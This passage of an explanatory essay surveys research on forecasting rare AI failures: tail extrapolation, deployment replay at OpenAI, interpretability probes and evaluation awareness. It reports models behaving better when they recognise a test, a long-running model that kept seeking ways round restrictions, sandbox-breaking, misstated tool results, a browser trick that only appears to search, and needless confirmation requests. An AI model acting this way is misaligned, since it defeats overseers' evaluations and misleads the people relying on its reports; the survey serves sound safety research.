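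The result does not show which approach would work better for dangerous behaviour in a large model. Searching fails when triggers are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash. Extrapolation can fail when a rare input activates machinery that ordinary inputs never use, because recombining ordinary states may not reveal that machinery.

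The tests also covered only single output tokens at temperature zero, after inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. A harmful plan could take thousands of tokens and depend on what other people or programs do, which makes its probability much harder to define, let alone estimate.

### Since Christiano's return

Paul Christiano, a senior author of the paper on random networks, returned to the centre as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes how far the research has to go. Anyone can run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and measure how often it solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but Christiano can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

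The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has an explanation good enough to predict it, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, and Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%. Mathematicians can usually explain the patterns they discover, but they discovered most of them by hand, whereas gradient descent makes trillions of adjustments that no one has examined.

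The centre does not seem to have published any new results on trained networks since then. In mid-November 2026, the newest post on its blog was still the June account, whose author admits that the centre doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator needs advice about structure. The centre's public contest, with $100,000 in prizes, was also about random networks. It aimed to improve methods that "break down as the depth grows", according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). For the final round, which closed in October, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specified networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

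Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

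## How well do tests predict behaviour after release?

Nobody can yet calculate a large model's failure rate from its weights, so developers test a model before release and expect it to behave much the same way for users. One difficulty is that users send far more queries than developers test. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Users who send a billion queries, which takes less than a day on the busiest services, will get about 1,000 harmful answers.

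A clean result on 1,000 tests is weak evidence about how a model will behave after release. A model that fails on 0.3% of queries, or three million in a billion, would still pass all 1,000 tests 5% of the time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that it takes about ten million samples to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

Many tests also record only one answer to each query, which hides how close the model came to failing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to trick them. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B,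 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast behaviour after release. (Erik Jones of Anthropic is not the Jones who studied soft tokens.) The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Even if a model passed every test, some queries will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

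Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| How rare the query is | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
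| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer could run 1,000 of these tests without seeing a failure and still forecast that the worst of a million queries will fail about one time in 15.

To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

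ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b gives the score that one query in n will reach, −(ln n + b)/a. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel, the pattern that gives a straight line.

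Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to get instructions out of Claude. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

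Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes a single forward pass, although a model could word the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast how often Claude would choose a power-seeking or self-protecting option in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts matter most for questions where no tested system prompt had made the bad option more likely than the alternative, and on those the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

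A failure can also become likely when many queries each carry a small risk. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, using the fitted line to estimate the untested high values.

The longest of these extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold beyond the range they tested, but checking this would take a test as large as the deployment.

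### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of the method's errors, one of which usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in 1,001 would reach the highest of 1,000 test scores. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, such a score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line is too steep. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time. For safety, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low.

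Other errors depend on the model. The true line may bend upwards beyond the tested range, or the tests may lack a rare kind of input on which the model does much worse. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of this rare kind. A set of 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the other kinds of input. A billion queries after release would contain about 10,000 of the rare kind.

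Failures can cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes a small OpenAI model that made about 82% of its mistakes on one type of school mathematics problem when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Tests that used only other fractions would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

On real prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. The queries in the Anthropic study were probably more alike, since for each substance the same model wrote them all from the same instruction.

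Improving the line cannot fix this if scores on common inputs are a poor guide to scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the models to make their behaviour easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning that hardly altered the model cut it about threefold.

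A model trained this way could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, in text the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. But they had to know about the rare kind of prompt to include it in the training, so the method doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought of.

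### Making the failure common

Another way to study a rare failure is to alter the model so that it fails often. Angell and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal state that makes harmful answers more likely, shifted the state in that direction, and sampled answers from the altered model. They then reweighted the answers to correct for the change, using importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton had applied to inputs. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

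Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), used a whole series of models between the altered one and the original. At each token they mixed the two models' scores:

mixed score = α × original's score + (1 − α) × altered model's score

At α = 0 the mixture is a version of Qwen 3 4B that rarely refuses a request, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary Qwen 3 4B. They found that once the failure rate is below a half, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the mixture fails 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the forecast failure rate for the ordinary model is one in 10,000.

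They tried this on harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to pick out the prompts it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their forecasts matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. Because this tests only ranking, it doesn't establish how accurate the probabilities are. The straight line is also only an observation about one small model.

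Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and moves towards rarer behaviour in stages. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever direct sampling was possible, but nobody has checked them for rarer events. This problem is common in forecasts of rare failures, because they are easiest to check when the failures are frequent enough to sample directly, which is also when forecasts are least needed.

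### Replaying real conversations

All the methods so far forecast what a model will do on a stated collection of prompts. OpenAI has tried to make that collection resemble real use, by giving a new model the conversations that users had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick recent ChatGPT conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
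2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with a violent crime.
4. Use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast.

Running the same checks on real replies after the release shows how accurate the forecast was. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for them.

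OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. The team later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these revised forecasts. The table gives six of the 20 revised forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
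|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The worst, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

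Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's ordinary tests, which use prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave. They used both to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the ordinary tests in 7. The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately in six of the nine categories that both methods covered.

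Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gave a better forecast than the simulation for nine of the 20 behaviours, and the simulation was no more accurate overall. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed, and that the simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 that changed by at least half. I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours picked for having changed, and nobody knows before the release which those will be. The simulation's advantage is that it can warn of a change, as it did when it forecast a threefold rise in false statements about tools.

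Replaying older conversations with a new model can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found it only after release. When the team later replayed older conversations using GPT-5.1, an automated search of the replies found the trick. The team acknowledges that one success with a fairly common behaviour is limited evidence.

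Replaying does not remove the problem of scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one case in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate these experiments can forecast. Forecasting rarer behaviour would still require extrapolation or an altered model.

### New uses, tools and long tasks

Replayed conversations come from people who were using the old model, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. Williams and colleagues warn that the method's success within one series of models doesn't show that it would still work after a large change in capabilities. Extrapolation carries the same risk. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two collections of prompts can have very different worst cases even if they are almost identical by standard statistical measures.

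OpenAI measured the effect of using old conversations by replaying about 100,000 from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase. But WildChat contains little agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with such work.

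Tool use is hard to replay even with recent data. A website may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model the original record, the files as they stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to live services. Another model, shown a real and a simulated continuation, then mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%. Without these aids the figure was 11.6%.

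Long tasks can create conditions that a short test never reaches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some sequences of actions were unacceptable even though each step looked harmless. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and began to monitor whole tasks, then restored limited access. Running the old tests many more times would probably not have revealed the problem, because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods.

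### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently when a test is recognisable as one. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that their output expressed suspicion of a test more often than that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

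When a model suspects it is being tested, its behaviour after release is harder to predict, and how much harder depends on how the suspicion affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, internal readings from Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A forecaster would need to know both to correct the test results.

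One small experiment suggests that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, compares how often models cheat on a tempting task with and without an opening line saying that the task is part of a benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. If tests always gave such a cue and real use never did, testers would measure 7% where users would see 34%, and running more tests would not close the gap.

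Other evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models showed the same pattern. Recognising a possible test may not have caused the safer behaviour, since an obviously dangerous scene may both look like a test and be easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model's reasoning concluded that it was probably in a test, but it still took the unsafe action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

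Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of every group of ordinary tests. Mentions of a test of its alignment appeared in its private reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 27% of one set of tests for scheming. But dangerous situations are rare in ordinary conversations, so testers who want to know how a model would behave in one usually have to invent it, and an invented situation is easier to recognise as a test.

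### Why chaos is not to blame

Chaos makes single outcomes hard to forecast, but it usually doesn't change how often each outcome occurs if conditions stay the same. OpenAI's replays fit this pattern. A replayed reply would seldom match the wording of a real one, because the sampler makes new random choices each time, but most of the predicted rates were about right.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors to a different cause by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations a second time. Over so many replies, random choices and rounding should largely average out. The big error for the calculator trick remained, so it came from some difference between the simulation and the real service, most likely in the software that generated the replies. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Unlike on the pinball table, a single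 correction would remove most of the error, as one would expect if the forecaster had only lacked information.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The result for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the result for another. But estimates from a varied set of requests still predicted both the average and the worst risk on untested requests.

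A new kind of task, or a cue that reveals a test, is more like a change in the rule of the logistic map. A forecaster who had counted a million years under the old rule could still get the new rates completely wrong and would need to observe the new rule to correct them. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits this explanation. After the company built tests from the incidents, improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

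## What do a model's internals add to a forecast?

Testing is a good way to forecast a model's behavior when new inputs resemble the tested ones. When they don't, a forecaster may learn more from the model's weights and internal activity than from its past answers. Interpretability, the study of these internals, can explain how a network works or forecast what it will do, but either is possible without the other. An engineer can forecast every answer by running an exact copy of the network, without knowing how it works. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee a precise forecast, since a physicist who understands lightning can't predict which tree it will strike.

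*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that even a complete description of a network is not enough to understand it. Students can understand the fewer than 100 lines of code needed to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and every value the network computes, yet nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress a network that classifies ImageNet photographs to fewer than about 100,000 numbers, and nobody could make sense of those either. Much of what such a network learns may be incompressible, because the world is full of arbitrary facts,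 such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil.

That argument concerns everything a network does. A forecaster usually has a narrower question, which may have a short answer even if there is no short description of the whole network. Park's critics replied similarly to the argument from irreducibility.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs reveals what it will do on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. The true strings were properly nested, like (()()), and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like). Two rules fit all these examples:

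- Equal count: a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: a string is true if it has equal numbers and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, so that test didn't reveal how differently they would treat strings on which the rules disagree. Li and colleagues gave them 1,000 such strings, including `)(`, which is true by equal count and false by nesting. Sixty-six networks classified all of these strings as true, and 28 classified at least 90% of them as false. Another 18 went by the first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on many familiar strings. Most of the rest were somewhere in between. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data moved the share of "false" answers by more than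 90 percentage points.

Each network produces its answer at a marker that ends the string, where units called attention heads set how much each earlier bracket contributes. Li and colleagues looked for heads that separated the positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones from all the other positions. In the string `())`, such a head would give the third bracket clearly more attention than the first two, or clearly less. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Comparing totals does not obviously require tracking these positions, so a qualifying head suggests that the network uses the nesting rule.

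The forecast was that networks with such a head would follow the nesting rule. One-layer networks never had one and never learned nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of those strings had no such head, so its absence was a weaker clue.

### The gain over knowing the training settings

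A forecaster who knows only how many layers a network has and how its developers trained it might do just as well as one who knows its internals. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of information by their AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
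|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings and size only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had seen other networks with similar settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. When it had never seen a network's combination of depth and weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero), the settings were hardly better than guessing, and the internals were clearly more useful. When networks with identical settings behaved differently, the internals also helped to tell them apart.

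A second experiment used 79 larger networks that differ essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not help predict their behavior. The networks turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while one that has learned the structure of the sentence moves "does". Both rules fit the training examples. An attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted the structural rule with an AUROC of 0.76.

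A developer who had thought of the unfamiliar strings could run the network on them, which would be quicker and more accurate than forecasting from its internals. Internals would be most valuable for inputs nobody has thought of, but Li and colleagues knew which two rules to look for. Their five summary statistics didn't depend on that knowledge. However, turning those statistics into a forecast took 150 networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known, and the developer of a very large model has no such collection.

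### A sign that works against what it predicts

Some of the attention heads were good signs of an outcome even though they worked against it, just as fire engines in a street are a good sign of a fire although they are there to put it out.

Li and colleagues found two main types of qualifying head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. Sign-matching heads, which are much more common, do this only if closing brackets still outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. To find out what the heads contribute, the researchers made every head pay equal attention to all earlier tokens and ran the networks again. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less, as expected if those heads help carry it out. Networks with sign-matching heads followed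 it more, because those heads had been suppressing the rule, even though they were about as good an indicator of it as violation-detecting heads.

Sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, a correct forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster understood the cause.

This result holds when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. But when they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecast itself, equalising attention tended to weaken the nesting rule whichever type of head a network had. This may be partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favouring the other positions on unfamiliar strings. The question-forming networks are a clearer example of a sign that isn't a cause, because disabling their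 telltale heads changed how often they followed the structural rule by less than one percentage point on average.

### Internals or more questions?

The forecaster of the bracket networks had seen none of their answers to the unfamiliar kind of string. Forecasters often have a few relevant answers, and looking inside the model is worthwhile only if it adds to what those answers show. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed its own hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. A stronger language model saw ten of a copy's decisions and guessed the rule, and another model applied that guess to 90 new cases.

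For copies trained without explanations, forecasts based on the ten decisions alone were 75.0% correct. Adding the gradient, which measures how strongly each fact affects the decision, raised this to 77.9%, and a refined version called relevance patching raised it to 79.7%. Several popular tools gave no reliable gain, including the sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal state as a small number of active features that researchers can label. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly captured which facts were in the prompt and their values, whereas the gradient captured which facts mattered to the decision.

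Knowing what form the rule could take also helped. A simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees it could find that fitted the ten decisions got 77.1% right without looking inside the model. Internals helped most when few decisions were available. Relevance patching added about ten percentage points with only three decisions, and this gain shrank as the number of decisions grew. For the most complicated rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

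### Forecasting an answer before it begins

A model processes the whole prompt before it chooses its first token. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used the model's internal activity at that moment to forecast a rough numerical summary of the answer, rather than its words. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, represents each token. The summary is the average of these lists over all the tokens in the answer.

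The training data were 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with four answers sampled for each. The seeds differed, so the four summaries differed too. He and Jiralerspong compared four predictors:

- A linear predictor multiplies the activations of the prompt's last token by fixed weights and adds them up.
- A small neural network (an MLP) uses 32 averages taken along the whole prompt.
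- A Gaussian predictor takes the MLP's forecast as the centre of a bell curve and also forecasts how widely the answers will spread around it.
- A flow predictor turns random noise, step by step, into a sample of plausible answer summaries.

They scored forecasts of the average answer by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the overall average)

A useless forecast therefore scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For the spread, a rank correlation measures whether the prompts with the widest forecast spread also had the most varied answers. The table also includes two collections that the predictors had not trained on: WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

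| Prompts | R², linear | R², MLP | R², flow | Rank correlation of spread, Gaussian | Rank correlation of spread, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| WeirdChat | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

One reading of a prompt was enough to predict fairly well whether its answers would vary, which normally takes repeated sampling. The predictors were less accurate about how much the answers would vary, overestimating the variance by between 30% and 96%.

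The forecasts also worked with another model's activations. When He and Jiralerspong replaced Qwen3.5's activations with those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading the same prompts, the MLP's R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. For Google's Gemma 4 12B it fell from 0.85 to 0.82. This makes the method more practical, since a developer could use one small model to forecast several others. But it also suggests that much of the score comes from the prompt rather than from anything specific to the model answering it. Almost any model will answer a question about cooking with text about cooking. Forecasts of the spread were poor for Gemma 4 even with its own activations, with a rank correlation of about zero for the Gaussian predictor and 0.37 for the flow.

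To test whether such forecasts help predict behaviour, He and Jiralerspong used probes, small classifiers that detect signs of a behaviour in a model's activations. They trained the probes on real answers, applied them to forecast ones, and compared the results with those of probes trained directly on the prompt's activations. On 532 held-out WeirdChat prompts, using the MLP's forecast predicted behaviour better for all four groups of behaviour, which included deception and safety failures, though some of the gains were small. Forecasting the whole spread of answers didn't consistently improve on the MLP's single average.

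The predictor calculates its forecast from the prompt's activations, so the forecast can't contain any information that wasn't already in them. The gain presumably comes from the half-million ordinary conversations from which the predictor learned how prompts relate to answers. The direct probe learned only from the much smaller set of WeirdChat prompts with labelled answers. Another language model labelled those answers, and He and Jiralerspong had not checked the labels extensively against human judgements.

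Forecasters can predict more once the model has started answering. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites work in which probes identified a reasoning model's final answer well before it appeared in the text. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows such forecasts token by token through the chain of thought, partly because the written reasoning may mislead.

### One number inferred from answers

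Forecasters can sometimes summarise a model's state without looking inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to predict a model's answers from a single number z, its degree of belief that something is true. One of their tasks was to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. The others concerned kidney disease and the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they asked a model 16 questions, some about how likely the event was and others about what to do. They assumed that the probability of a "yes" to a decision follows

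ln[ P(yes) / (1 − P(yes)) ] = α + β ln[ z / (1 − z) ]

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. With α = 2.77 and β = 4, for example, the model is evenly split when z is one third. It says yes 94% of the time when z is 50%, and 16% of the time when z is 25%.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from one group of answers and used it to forecast the others. For highly capable models, these forecasts ordered a pair of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, asking for a probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions changed more when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

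So for a yes-or-no uncertainty, asking a capable model a question may be enough, and may take much less work than studying its activations. The result doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to z. Also, z does not always stay fixed. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give a probability each time, about half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the sampled reasoning.

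### What internals cannot supply

A model's internals can show which rule it has learned and which prompts will get variable answers, but not which inputs it will receive. An attention head may indicate that a model will reject strings like `)(`, but forecasting how often it will do so also requires knowing how often users will send such strings. Mechanistic estimates from the weights also need a description of the inputs.

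A prompt's activations also don't contain the sampler's random seed, so they don't determine which answer it will draw. He and Jiralerspong's predictors therefore had to give all four answers to a prompt the same probability of bad behaviour.

Chaos limits forecasts in a different way. In the soft-token loops that Jones studied, the network's derivatives predicted how long a loop would linger near a vanished pattern, but the exact path of a chaotic loop is much harder to predict because a probe or an average keeps only part of the network's state. If such a summary described the state to within one part in a thousand, the error would reach full size after 8 to 23 steps at the growth rates Jones measured in models with seven or eight billion parameters. A predictor with the exact state and the same arithmetic could predict further ahead, but only by running the loop.

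### Judging interpretations by their predictions

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by what it predicts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for the word "doctor". If every doctor in its training data is a man, and every man a doctor, that data can't show whether a neuron linked to masculine words represents "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a male nurse can test this, because the two accounts predict different results for it.

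Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards. Analysing attention failed all three. That rating seems a little harsh, because in the bracket experiment attention patterns did predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, although establishing the link took a large population of networks.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, agree that an interpretation should predict when a model will work under new conditions and when it will fail. But they consider prediction necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to earlier training runs without knowing what causes it. They would rather explain why training produces a behaviour.

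The main objection to relying on prediction alone is that a forecast based on a correlation may fail when conditions change, which is when people most need it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point to probes that stop working on new kinds of data and to edits of a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. Suppose activity in one layer predicts that a model will refuse a request. That activity might cause the refusal, or something earlier in the network might cause both. If a new kind of request breaks the link between the activity and the refusal, a probe of that layer will fail without warning. Joshi and colleagues argue that a causal account would indicate in advance which changes should break the forecast, though they don't deny that such probes are useful.

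Results from the bracket networks partly support both sides. The forecast from attention heads got worse when the training settings were new, as Joshi and colleagues would expect, but it remained well above chance. Equalising attention barely affected accuracy on familiar strings, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24, so a causal test on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to what the heads do on unfamiliar ones. But Li and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role predicted a model's errors under new conditions better than features without one.

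A forecaster should therefore test a causal account, just like a correlation, on conditions that weren't used to find it before relying on it. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test by holding out whole combinations of training settings.

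## Do explanations help anyone predict a model's answers?

Few people can inspect a model's activations, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply helps with forecasting only if people who read it predict the model's other answers better than people who don't. Simulatability measures how well a person or another model can predict a model's outputs when given an explanation of it.

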